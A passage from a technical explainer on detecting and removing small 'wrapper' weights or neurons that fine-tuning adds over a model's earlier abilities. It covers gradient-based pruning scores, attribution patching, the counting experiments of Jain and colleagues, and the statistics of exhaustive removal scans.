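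Suppose instead that the wrapper in the two-weight example adds 2, so *w*₂ = 2 and the output is 7. Removing *w*₂ lowers the loss from 2 to 0. The gradient of *w*₂ is 2 and its score is 4. Using the true curvature of 1 correctly predicts the fall of 2, but using the empirical Fisher, which is 2² = 4, predicts a rise of 4. With a single example, the corrected score is always *s* − *s*²/2, where *s* is the original score. It turns negative once *s* exceeds 2, so a wrapper can be rejected because it raises the loss too much.

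This is a general risk in revival experiments. The theory behind the shortcut assumes that the model's predictions match the data, which is not true of a fine-tuned model that fails at its earlier task. Singh and Alistarh describe a version of their method for networks that have not finished training. It keeps the gradient term but uses the same approximation to the curvature.

**Optimal Brain Surgeon.** Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, use the whole Hessian. For each weight, they calculate how much the loss would rise if that weight were set to zero and the others were adjusted to compensate as well as possible. The rise is *w*² divided by twice the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. They tested the method on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In one case, Optimal Brain Damage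 deleted a weight that the network needed, and it could not relearn XOR even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a correct weight in every case they tried.

The computation grows with the square of the number of weights. For the small transformer, the matrix would have 9 trillion entries. Singh and Alistarh make the computation manageable by estimating the matrix from a few hundred examples and keeping only square blocks along the diagonal, which ignores interactions between weights in different blocks.

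Moving the other weights is also a problem in principle because it is a form of retraining, so if performance returns afterwards, the adjustment may have produced it. In the two-weight example, a version of the method that kept the gradient term could delete *w*₁ and raise *w*₂ to 5. This would reduce the loss on the single example to zero, but the network would answer 5 for every string.

### Flat regions and integrated gradients

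The curvature correction uses only the loss near the current weights, so it misses changes further away when the loss is flat nearby. Suppose fine-tuning has disabled a ReLU unit by adding a large negative constant, *b* = −10, to its input. The unit should output the number of a's, *x*, but it now outputs ReLU(*x* + *b*), which is zero for any string with fewer than ten a's. For five a's, half the squared error is 12.5, and removing *b* brings it to zero. But a small change to *b* leaves the unit switched off, so the gradient and curvature with respect to *b* are both zero. On every string with fewer than ten a's, *b* therefore scores zero, even though it is a perfect wrapper.

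Units stuck in a flat part of their range like this are called saturated. In such regions, the gradients of smoother units are very small rather than zero, so the score is too low.

Normalisation layers can also flatten the loss. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales each feature map to a standard size. Shrinking a map slightly before this step has almost no effect, because the layer scales it back up, but setting it to zero destroys its content. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues therefore placed their gates after the normalisation layers, and their scores then agreed much better with measured removals.

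Integrated gradients handle flat regions by averaging the gradient along the whole path to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to measure how much each input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. The method moves the inputs in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each input's average gradient by its total change. These products add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

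The same formula works for weights. As *b* moves from 0 to −10, its gradient is non-zero only on the first half of the route and averages −1.25 over the whole route. Multiplying this average by −10 gives 12.5, the exact improvement from removing *b*.

This takes many gradient computations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of the right value. Doing this separately for each weight would be much slower than a scan, which gets the exact answer from one run per weight. The method saves time only if all the weights move together, so that the same 20 to 300 gradients cover every weight.

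The scores then depend heavily on the baseline. If every weight in the two-weight example moves from zero to its fine-tuned value, *w*₁ scores −10 and *w*₂ scores −2. These add up to −12, the correct difference in loss between the fine-tuned network and one with no working weights, which cannot count at all. But neither score is positive, so the wrapper goes undetected.

The pretrained weights are a more useful baseline. In them, *w*₁ is already 1, so only *w*₂ changes, from 0 to 1. The scores are 0 and 0.5 respectively, which isolate the wrapper and give the exact benefit of removing it. This baseline requires a copy of the pretrained model, and the score measures the effect of returning a weight to its pretrained value. That is the same as removing the weight here only because *w*₂ started at zero.

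## Counting models that recover their earlier task

The toy network simplifies an experiment by Jain and colleagues, who took two kinds of transformer that could count a's and fine-tuned them to count b's. They generated the weights of the first kind from a short program, so they knew how it counted. The second kind learned to count from examples, as an ordinary language model would.

### The planted correlation

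Jain and colleagues deliberately gave their models a shortcut. In a chosen share of the fine-tuning strings, b's outnumbered a's by a fixed amount, which was one for the trained model. Counting a's and adding one gives the correct number of b's on every string only if all the strings have this pattern. If 80% do, the shortcut gives wrong answers on most of the rest, and training keeps pushing the model towards counting b's.

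Testing a model on strings without the pattern shows which method it has learned. One compiled model, fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.01 on correlated strings only, gave the right number of b's for 98.3% of correlated test strings and 0.2% of uncorrelated ones. A copy fine-tuned without the correlation got 98.8% of the uncorrelated strings right. The first model had clearly learned the shortcut. Its output matched the number of a's on only 4.2% of the uncorrelated strings, so the output alone doesn't show whether it still counted a's internally.

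### One weight in a compiled model

*Tracr* is a compiler that translates a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. Its developers wanted models with a known mechanism so that researchers could test tools for interpreting networks on them.

Jain and colleagues compiled a program into a transformer with three blocks. The program marks every a in a string, counts the marks and outputs the total. Each block contains an attention head, which gathers information from other positions in the string, and a two-layer MLP, which processes the result at each position. Most compiled weights are zero, which can make training unstable, so the researchers first added a little random noise to them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model for 10,000 steps at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1.

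After fine-tuning on correlated strings, removing a single weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. Models fine-tuned without the correlation did not show this gain. Jain and colleagues found a removable wrapper at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 but not at 0.1. They saw the same pattern when they removed up to 20 weights or neurons.

This is a large effect for one weight, but the compiled model probably didn't recover fully. It counted perfectly before fine-tuning, and if its accuracy rose by just over 60 points from 4.2%, about a third of its answers were still wrong.

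Accuracy can also jump if the removal leaves the model giving the same answer every time. Some counts are more common than others in random strings, so a damaged model that always answered "2" would be right fairly often. Jain and colleagues checked for this by plotting how often the model gave each answer before and after the removal. It still gave several different answers afterwards, so it was not giving a constant output. Measuring accuracy separately for each true count would be a stricter test, since a model can vary its answers and still favour the common ones.

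The plot labels, B1WV97-0 for the model fine-tuned at 0.01 and B1WK148-1 for the one fine-tuned at 0.001, appear to refer to the value and key matrices of the attention head in block 1. (The key matrix helps determine which positions the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what it copies from them.) In the compiled model, that head also picks out the a's. If so, the removed weights were part of the layer that does the counting rather than a separate "add one" step after it, and the wrapper was less separate from the original capability than *v* is in the toy network. Fine-tuning had shifted the result of the count, and removing one weight mostly undid the shift.

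Attention maps support the claim that the old mechanism survived. After fine-tuning on correlated strings, the model still attended to the a's and almost ignored the b's. Without the correlation, a model fine-tuned at 0.01 learned to attend to the b's while still attending to the a's. At 0.1, the original pattern broke down.

The highest learning rate at which the old mechanism survives depends on the task. Jain and colleagues compiled another model to find the fifth-largest letter in a string. It sorted the letters in one block and read off the answer in a later one. They then fine-tuned it to find the letter at a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning changed the reading step and left the sorting intact. At 0.001 and 0.01, it damaged the sorting, although the counting mechanism had survived at those rates. The single-weight results cover only the counting model.

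### How Jain and colleagues chose what to remove

The published pseudocode uses the gradient-times-weight score for both kinds of model. The candidates are single weights in the compiled models and matrix rows in the trained ones. The paper does not describe an exhaustive scan.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers picked the single weights. Their plots compare the intact model with four versions, each missing a different weight, but the pseudocode with *K* = 1 would select only one. They may have removed the four highest-scoring weights separately, or tried many weights and plotted the ones that worked. They do not appear to have released code that would settle the question.

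A gain of 60 points is too large to be a lucky result among many attempts, so the experiment shows that such a weight exists. It is weaker evidence that the gradient score can find it. If the researchers found the weight by trial and error, the score may have ranked it low.

The experiments on neurons are a better test of the score, because they needed only a ranking and a cut-off, and the pseudocode describes both. But the paper doesn't compare the ranking with the measured effect of removing each neuron, so a scan might have found a smaller set that worked just as well.

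### A few neurons in a trained model

For the trained models, Jain and colleagues generated strings of a's, b's and c's from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace a symbol with one of several sequences until only letters remain. The strings have some of the nested structure of real language, but the researchers know exactly what the data contains. Each example had markers for the task and the letter, then a string of 250 letters and the answer. A typical task was to count the a's in the last 40 positions.

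The model was the 3-million-weight transformer described earlier. It learned five tasks in pretraining, including counting single letters, counting pairs of letters and finding the sixth occurrence of a letter. It was then fine-tuned on a single task, counting b's, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

The main removal experiment used models whose pretraining rarely included counting b's. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's. Accuracy on counting b's fell at the same time, as it does in the toy network without *v*.

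Fifteen neurons are a tiny fraction of the network's roughly 10,400 matrix rows, but they contain many weights. Each row has 192 or 768 weights, so removing 5 to 15 rows zeroes between 960 and 11,520 weights, or up to 0.4% of the model. The result localises the wrapper to a few neurons, but it doesn't show whether removing a few weights within them would have been enough.

Jain and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model fine-tuned to find the sixth b instead of the sixth a, again with a fixed offset between the two positions. They report consistent findings, so the result is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of counting.

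### When a removable wrapper forms

Three conditions affected whether removal worked: the learning rate, the share of correlated strings, and how often pretraining had included the fine-tuned task.

The first two interact. In models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining, Jain and colleagues found the following:

- At 10⁻⁴, a removable wrapper formed only when every fine-tuning string had the correlation.
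- At 10⁻⁵, it also formed with smaller shares of correlated strings, but not without any.
- At 10⁻⁶, it formed whatever the share, including zero.

A likely explanation is that small training steps leave the model little room to build a new way of counting, so it adjusts the one it has. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Without the correlation, models fine-tuned at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ learned to count b's with 100% and 99.8% accuracy, while the model fine-tuned at 10⁻⁶ reached only 51.8%. The wrapper in that last model belonged to a task it had only half learned, so recovering the earlier task there is less impressive than recovering it in a model that had mastered the new one.

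The correlation makes a wrapper more likely because once adding 1 gives the right answer on every example, the loss is low and further training changes the model little. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how common small wrappers are. Real fine-tuning data can contain accidental patterns, but few are likely to be as simple as a constant offset that holds in every example.

Pretraining frequency affects the accuracy of the intact models. The models in the table were pretrained for 200,000 steps and then fine-tuned only on correlated strings. The columns differ in how many pretraining examples asked about b in each task that used a letter. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on uncorrelated strings, first for counting a's and then for counting b's. All nine models got at least 99.7% of the b counts right on correlated strings.

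| Fine-tuning learning rate | b in 0.1% of examples | b in 10% | b in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 / 0 | 51.6 / 30.5 | 97.6 / 73.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 17.5 / 0 | 13.5 / 3.6 | 41.2 / 19.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 15.2 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 9.4 | 19 / 16 |

With b in 0.1% of the examples, the pretrained model counted b's correctly only 27.1% of the time. Fine-tuning taught it the shortcut, and it could no longer count either letter correctly on ordinary strings. With b in 30% of the examples, the pretrained model could already count both letters. Fine-tuning at the smallest rate left most of that ability visible, so there was little to recover.

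Frequency seems to matter mainly because it affects whether the model learns to count b's before fine-tuning. The model with b in 10% of its examples counted b's correctly 15.8% of the time after 50,000 steps of pretraining, compared with 99.9% after 200,000 steps. Fine-tuning the 50,000-step model at 10⁻⁶ on correlated strings reduced its accuracy on a's to 6.3%, compared with 51.6% in the table. The frequency of b was the same in both cases, although the longer pretraining may also have made counting a's more robust.

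Jain and colleagues found removable wrappers both in models that lacked the new skill, counting b's, and in models that already had it. Some of the models that already had it, fine-tuned at 10⁻⁴ without any correlation, had learned what the paper calls an inhibitor, a wrapper that stops the model from using an ability it still has. In these models, removing neurons only partly restored performance on the earlier task, and mainly after the longest pretraining.

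### Reading the count without removing anything

Removing neurons changes the model, so a revival could be a side effect of the damage. A probe avoids this problem because it leaves the network fixed. It is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal numbers. Jain and colleagues trained a single linear layer for each of the six blocks to predict the number of a's from that block's output at the answer position.

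In most of the fine-tuned models, the probes recovered the number of a's about as well as in the pretrained model, and accuracy rose from block to block in a similar way. Probe accuracy dropped when the model had rarely counted b's in pretraining and the learning rate was 10⁻⁵ or higher. It was better when more of the fine-tuning strings had the correlation, which is also when removal worked best. Probing and removal have different weaknesses, but they identify the same models as having kept the old count.

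Probes are less useful for finding the wrapper. If a block's output represents the number of a's plus one, a linear probe can learn to read "6" as "5". The probe will then score as well after the wrapper acts as before it, so high accuracy in the last block doesn't mean the wrapper acts later. A probe can also succeed on information that the model no longer uses. In these experiments, the removals provide the missing evidence because they made the model output the right count again.

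### Retraining on the earlier task

Jain and colleagues' other check was reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the fine-tuned model on its earlier task again. If the ability has survived, the model should recover it faster than a comparable model could learn it. Their baseline was a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and had to learn to count a's.

Models that could count b's before fine-tuning recovered the count of a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000 steps. The baseline needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and reached it only at the higher of the two learning rates.

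The comparison within the slower group is the relevant one for wrappers, because that is the group in which removing 5 to 15 neurons worked. The reduction from 4,500 steps to 3,000 is modest, but it doesn't contradict the removal results. Training adjusts all the weights a little at a time and has no special tendency to delete a wrapper, so it can take longer than the few hundred steps one might expect if only a small wrapper stood in the way. Within this group, models fine-tuned on correlated strings recovered faster than the others, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts.

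A harder version of the test used models trained to give wrong answers on the earlier task, reporting the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models relearned the correct count about as quickly as the ordinary fine-tuned ones, and faster than a new model or the baseline. Probes could also still recover the number of a's from them, so much of the ability had survived training directly against the old answers.

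However, fast retraining cannot show that a wrapper is small, because retraining would also be fast if fine-tuning had made many slight changes throughout the network that a few hundred steps could reverse. Removal is the only method in the paper that tests localisation.

### Stories instead of strings

To test more realistic models, Jain and colleagues trained transformers with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models. Each story came with instructions, such as to include a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models in three ways to stop them writing twists. One used only stories without twists. The other two also changed the instructions, for example by placing a request for a twist before stories that had none.

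Probes showed that the fine-tuned models had lost very little of their internal information about whether a story contained a twist, especially at the lower learning rate. Retraining gave a similar result. The fairest comparison is between the models trained to ignore requests for a twist and a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining, because both initially produced twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the fine-tuned models reached 56% and 44%, depending on the earlier learning rate, and the control reached 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 81%, and the control reached 44%.

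These percentages are rough, because they come from a classifier that was right 92% of the time and some of them fall and rise again during training. Their direction still clearly shows that the fine-tuned models had kept something that helped them write twists.

The experiment by Jain and colleagues supports the claim that abilities survive fine-tuning in models of English text. But they did not remove any weights or neurons from the story models, so it gives no evidence that a few neurons hide those abilities. The change could just as well be spread over thousands of rows.

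### What later work adds

Later studies support the claim that the earlier ability survives fine-tuning more strongly than the claim that the fine-tuned behaviour is located in a few weights. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies is close to reverse fine-tuning, and has the advantage that the retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions.

Palit and colleagues also found hidden knowledge, but a shift in a common direction hid it, and such a shift is not necessarily confined to a few weights. The counting models may have developed compact wrappers because the shortcut they had to learn was simple.

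*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* notes that earlier studies of how fine-tuning changes circuits in language models concentrated on tasks the pretrained models already did well, which further limits what we can learn from those studies. The paper instead tracks circuits during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks where training brings large gains. A wrapper needs an existing capability that nearly solves the new task, so there is less reason to expect a small, cleanly removable addition when the model has much more to learn.

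The large effect of one weight may also be unusual. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found only tiny changes in the loss when they removed single weights from small language models, although they were not looking for wrappers. A compiled model is a favourable case because most of its weights start at or near zero. Setting one of these weights to zero after fine-tuning nearly restores its original value, which is rarely true of a weight learned in pretraining.

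## How closely gradient scores match measured removals

Jain and colleagues did not check their gradient scores against measured removals, but pruning researchers have often tested whether a gradient score ranks units in the same order as an exhaustive scan does. Their results apply only partly to revival, because most of their networks recognise images and the researchers were looking for units that a network could spare.

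### Rank correlations in image networks

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists put the units in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one list reverses the other.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared the absolute change in the loss from removing each feature map with a first-order score, which is the map's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues compared the squared change in the loss with scores from gates after the normalisation layers. The table gives the rank correlations. The "Within layers" column shows the average of the correlations calculated separately for each layer, and the other columns show correlations across all layers together.

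| Year | Network and training data | Within layers | All layers, raw scores | All layers, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 2016 | AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 2016 | AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2016 | VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 2016 | VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.87 | 0.97 | – |
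| 2019 | VGG11-BN, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.999 | – |
| 2019 | DenseNet-201, ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.93 | – |

The raw 2016 scores were nearly useless for comparing maps in different layers, because they were systematically higher in the first layers. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer corrected this. But the correction is risky for revival because it gives every layer scores of the same overall size, so the top map in a layer where no removal matters can outrank a wrapper elsewhere. The 2019 scores did not need rescaling.

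The match also varied between layers of the same network. In the bird version of VGG-16, it was 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.54 in the eighth, and it was generally worst in the middle layers.

A high correlation across all layers may also mean only that the score identifies the layers that matter. When Molchanov and colleagues scored VGG11-BN's filters directly from their weights in 2019, the correlation was 0.98 across all layers but 0.63 within them. The within-layer correlation is more relevant when choosing which neuron in a layer to remove.

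Where the score is computed can matter more than the formula. In ResNet-18, moving the gates from after a normalisation layer to before it cut the correlation for the affected filters from 0.96 to 0.28. Adding the curvature term raised the correlation across all layers only from 0.92 to 0.96.

### How the match changes during training

Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018), in *RePr*, found that the match can get worse as a network learns. They measured the drop in accuracy from removing each filter in small image networks. Early in training, the Taylor score's correlation with this drop was close to the 0.73 in the table for VGG-16 on birds, but it "diminished significantly" as the networks converged. Their explanation is that a filter that has already learned something useful no longer has a large gradient, so a low score may mean the filter has finished learning, not that it is useless.

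The 2019 correlations came from fully trained networks, so gradient scores can still match measured removals after convergence. Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy instead of loss and used the 2016 score, which could explain why the two studies' results differed.

Their explanation should matter less for revival. A revival search computes gradients on the earlier task, which the fine-tuned model does badly, so the gradients have not shrunk through successful learning. In this respect the model resembles a network early in training, when gradient scores matched measured removals well. The exception is a model that fine-tuning has pushed into a flat region, where the gradient can be close to zero even though the loss is high.

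### Why the top of the ranking matters more

A correlation over all units depends mostly on the many units with little effect, which are the ones that matter for compression. A ranking can therefore be very accurate overall and still misrank the few removals that matter for revival.

Rank correlation barely depends on whether a score finds the few most helpful removals. If a score ranks the 4,224 feature maps of VGG-16 perfectly, except that it puts the ten whose removal helps most at the bottom, its rank correlation is still 0.986. With 3 million weights, the same mistake gives 0.99998. A score that ranks the top ten correctly and all the other maps at random has a correlation of about 0.01, yet it is the better one to use for revival.

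A more useful measure is recall, the share of the truly best removals that the score ranks near the top. If seven of the ten most helpful removals are among the ten highest scores, recall is 70%. The pruning papers report correlations instead, but *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) includes recall of the ten largest effects among its measures for language models.

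The comparison by Molchanov and colleagues also ignores sign, because it uses absolute or squared changes. A score that predicted a large improvement would count as correct even if the removal did equally large damage. In the two-weight example, the absolute scores and the absolute measured changes rank the weights in the same order, but the top-ranked weight is the wrong one to remove.

In the 2019 experiments on ResNet-18, the signed saliencies of Optimal Brain Damage made pruning unstable. When squared, they had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured effects of removal in the same network.

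The sizes of the largest effects may also be harder to predict than the order of all the effects. Pearson correlation compares values rather than ranks, so a few large values can dominate it. For VGG11-BN, the Pearson correlation across all layers was 0.80, while the rank correlation was 0.999. However, the Pearson correlations for the other two ImageNet networks from 2019 were higher, at 0.93 and 0.97.

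### Neurons and larger units in language models

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, compared the two methods in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, which they wanted to shrink to a model specialised in Python code. For each unit, they measured the absolute change in the loss on a batch of Python documents after removing it, and computed the first-order estimate of that change. The logarithms of the measured and estimated changes had a correlation of 0.80 for neurons, which they defined as a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together.

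For dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, the figure was 0.05. Removing one dimension means zeroing every weight that reads or writes it, in all the layers at once. A likely reason for the poor match is that this large change takes the model far outside the range where the slope gives a good estimate. The score therefore looks usable for neurons but may not work for larger units.

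The 0.80 doesn't show how well the score finds the top few neurons. Taking logarithms gives tiny effects as much influence as large ones, and taking absolute values discards the sign.

Better evidence on the sign comes from models that process both images and text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects for attention heads along a visual and a textual route, using 1,600 head-route pairs for each route. The rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.83, and the signs agreed in over 90% of cases. The match was closest for heads with large effects, which is what a revival search needs. But the compared heads appear to have been chosen using the estimate, so a head with a large true effect and a small estimate would have been included only by chance.

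### Two kinds of false negative

Research on *attribution patching* gives the clearest account of what gradient scores miss. Activation patching replaces a component's activation (its output) on one prompt with its activation on another, then measures how the model's answer changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient. Gradient-times-weight makes the same first-order estimate for setting a weight to zero.

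*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of this shortcut, attribution patching. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all their effects on a pair of prompts with two forward runs and one backward pass. But Kramár and colleagues found two common ways it can give a low score to a component that matters.

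Gradient scores can underrate keys and queries when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from others, then divides its attention among those positions. If one position already receives nearly all the attention, a small change to a key or query makes almost no difference, so the gradient is close to zero. Replacing the key or query completely can still move the attention elsewhere. In Pythia-12B, many of the components that the score wrongly ranked low were keys and queries.

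This could affect a revival search, because one of the single weights that Jain and colleagues removed appears to have been in a key matrix, where the score may be too low. To correct this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing so for all the keys and queries together takes less computation than two forward runs. The correction would be harder to apply to weights, because removing one weight from a key matrix changes the keys at every position.

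A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and its gradient score can be far off when these effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, ten times too small.

To detect such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect reveals the direct one. This takes little computation for the six-block transformer. Because the method discards the sign, it can help decide which weights to test for revival but not which ones to remove.

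The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. It is still approximate, and later work has concentrated on finding the estimates that remain wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring all the attention heads, flagging the unreliable estimates, and adding a curvature correction only to those.

### Neurons, weights and backpropagation

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of locating the ability to write Python in a language model with 14 million weights. They wanted to remove this ability so thoroughly that retraining would not bring it back. Their first approach removed neurons that were very active on Python and inactive on other text. The second removed individual weights, chosen by multiplying the activity before each weight by the activity after it.

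Removing weights worked "dramatically better" than removing neurons, which led to the conclusion that neurons were too coarse a unit. Using backpropagation to decide where and how to change the weights worked better still. These results support two ideas behind gradient-based revival: a behaviour may occupy only part of a neuron, and gradients give information about its location that activity does not.

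Sondej and colleagues chose both the neurons and the weights by activity, without first measuring the effect of each removal, so their comparison does not test gradients against an exhaustive scan. The backpropagation methods also adjusted many weights gradually instead of setting a few to zero, which may partly explain their better results.

In the same paper, Sondej and colleagues suspect that the zero gradients of switched-off neurons, described earlier, are also why ordinary unlearning leaves skills dormant in language models. On this account, once unlearning has switched off the relevant circuits, the gradient no longer leads to them. A gradient-based search for ways to revive an earlier task may fail for the same reason if fine-tuning has hidden that task by switching neurons off.

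They also tried locating the skill only once, with gradients from the original model. This worked about as well as their full method at first, but the gradients became outdated as the model changed. The 2019 pruning experiments showed a similar effect in ResNet-18, where recomputing the Taylor scores after each round of removals gave clearly better results than using the initial scores throughout.

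### The objection to oracle pruning

All these comparisons treat the measured effect of a removal as the right answer. For compression, that assumption is doubtful, because Feng and colleagues found only a very weak link between the loss just after pruning and performance after retraining. In VGG19, 71% of the randomly chosen sets of filters led to higher final accuracy than the set with the lowest loss after pruning. The Taylor score did no better on ResNet-50, where its correlation with final accuracy was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero.

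Retraining can repair the damage from removing the wrong units, and so hide how good the selection was. Michaud and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the units with the lowest scores was at first better than removing random ones. After about 5,400 steps of further training, the two models had almost identical losses, 1.30 and 1.301.

The objection does not apply to revival, which involves no retraining. Feng and colleagues note that in pruning methods that also skip retraining, scores derived from the oracle approach beat removing the smallest weights. In their own miniature network, a lower loss after pruning did predict higher accuracy when they removed two of the ten filters in a layer, with rank correlations between −0.60 and −0.76. The correlations weakened as they removed more filters.

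The objection does, however, weaken one common argument for gradient scores. If a network keeps its accuracy after gradient-based pruning and retraining, that is poor evidence that the score chose the right units. Tests without retraining are more informative. In LeNet3, a small network, Molchanov and colleagues could remove nearly as many neurons using the 2019 Taylor scores as using exact measurement before the loss reached a fixed limit.

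### A gradient shortlist followed by measurement

Since gradients are quick and removals are exact, the sensible procedure is to use both:

1. Compute the gradient-times-weight score of every weight on the earlier task.
2. Put the highest positive scores on a shortlist.
3. Remove each shortlisted weight on its own, measure the loss, and put the weight back.
4. Remove the weight with the largest measured improvement.
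5. Recompute the gradients and repeat until the loss reaches the target or no removal helps.

Kramár and colleagues recommend the same combination for activations, but they rank by absolute value. At the speeds assumed earlier, measuring 1,000 shortlisted weights takes under two minutes in the small transformer and about 17 minutes in the model with 7 billion weights.

Measuring the effect of removing each shortlisted weight corrects the false positives. In the two-weight example, a shortlist of both weights is enough to identify the wrapper, because the measurements show that removing the top-scoring weight does harm. But if thousands of large weights with large inputs have inflated scores, these false positives can push the wrapper off a shortlist of 1,000.

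To choose the length of the list, a researcher can scan one matrix completely and see how far down the gradient ranking its best removals fall. A 192 × 192 matrix has 36,864 weights, so the scan takes about an hour in the small transformer. If the best removals are usually in the top 1% of scores, the list should contain at least 30,000 of the 3 million weights, and testing 30,000 takes 50 minutes. The result may not hold for other matrices, particularly if the scanned one contains no key or query weights.

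Zhang and colleagues measure some components exactly and use the results to correct the estimates for the rest. They found that a few components account for most of the error, with four responsible for 80% of it in GPT-2. Many of the errors on a single prompt also had the same sign. They therefore measure a small sample of components, take the median error, and add it to every unmeasured estimate. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure more of the components with the largest estimates.

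This correction makes the estimates more accurate, but it shifts the estimates for all unmeasured components by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' second method can change the order because it learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. It can also learn which components are most likely to have large errors. For a revival search over millions of weights, learning a separate correction for each weight would require measuring them all, which the shortlist was meant to avoid.

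False negatives are harder to deal with, because nobody measures a weight that is not on the list. One check is to test some of the remaining weights at random. If a researcher tests 3,000 and none helps, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would. In a model with 3 million weights, nearly 3,000 could still help. The check can show that the score is not missing large numbers of helpful weights, but it cannot rule out a single missed wrapper.

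Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components to check several at once, then use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of the effects that the score may have missed. For revival, small random groups or whole rows are safer than large subsets, which are likely to include weights that the earlier task needs. In the small transformer, scanning every row is quick and can reveal a switched-off neuron whose gradient is zero. In a model with billions of weights, even that scan may be too slow. If so, a failed gradient search is weak evidence that no removable wrapper exists.

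## Sampling noise when millions of weights are compared

Removing a weight and measuring the loss gives the exact effect on the examples tested, but another sample from the same task would give a slightly different figure. This difference hardly matters for a single weight. A scan of 3 million weights, however, picks the largest of 3 million figures, which chance has probably inflated.

Gradient scores share this problem because each score is also an average of per-example values. If large positive and negative values nearly cancel, the average may be mostly noise. Using more examples reduces the noise in both methods but doesn't correct systematic errors in the gradient scores, such as those from curvature.

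### The best of 3 million useless weights

Suppose removing a useless weight changes whether the model is right on about 10 of 1,000 test examples, with gains and losses equally likely. Each change adds or subtracts one correct answer, so the net change has a mean of zero and a variance of about 10. Its standard deviation is therefore about √10 ≈ 3.2 answers, or 0.32 percentage points of accuracy.

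If a model has 3 million such weights with independent effects, the best of them will look much better than that by chance. About one value in 3 million from a normal distribution lies at least 5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless weight will seem to raise accuracy by about 1.6 points. A gain of 1 point is therefore weak evidence, since a few thousand useless weights would reach it. The gain of more than 60 points that Jain and colleagues got from a single weight is nearly 200 standard deviations. Noise would not explain it even if each removal changed every answer at random, because the best of 3 million would then gain only about 16 points.

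The table gives the largest gain to expect by chance, in percentage points, if every removal changes 1% of the answers.

| Candidates | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,400 rows | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 3 million weights | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

Adding candidates raises the figure slowly, while using 100 times as many examples cuts it to a tenth.

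These figures are rough, partly because the normal distribution is a poor approximation so far from the average. If each answer changes independently with a probability of 1%, an exact calculation puts the best of 3 million weights at about 17 answers, or 1.7 points. Correlated effects lower this figure, because weights in the same row feed the same neuron and will often change the same answers, so 3 million weights amount to fewer than 3 million independent draws. In the extreme case where all the weights in each row have identical effects, the first row of the table applies.

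### Testing on the same examples

The 0.32 points assume that the intact and altered models answer the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a paired comparison as

√(Var(*a* − *b*)/*n*),

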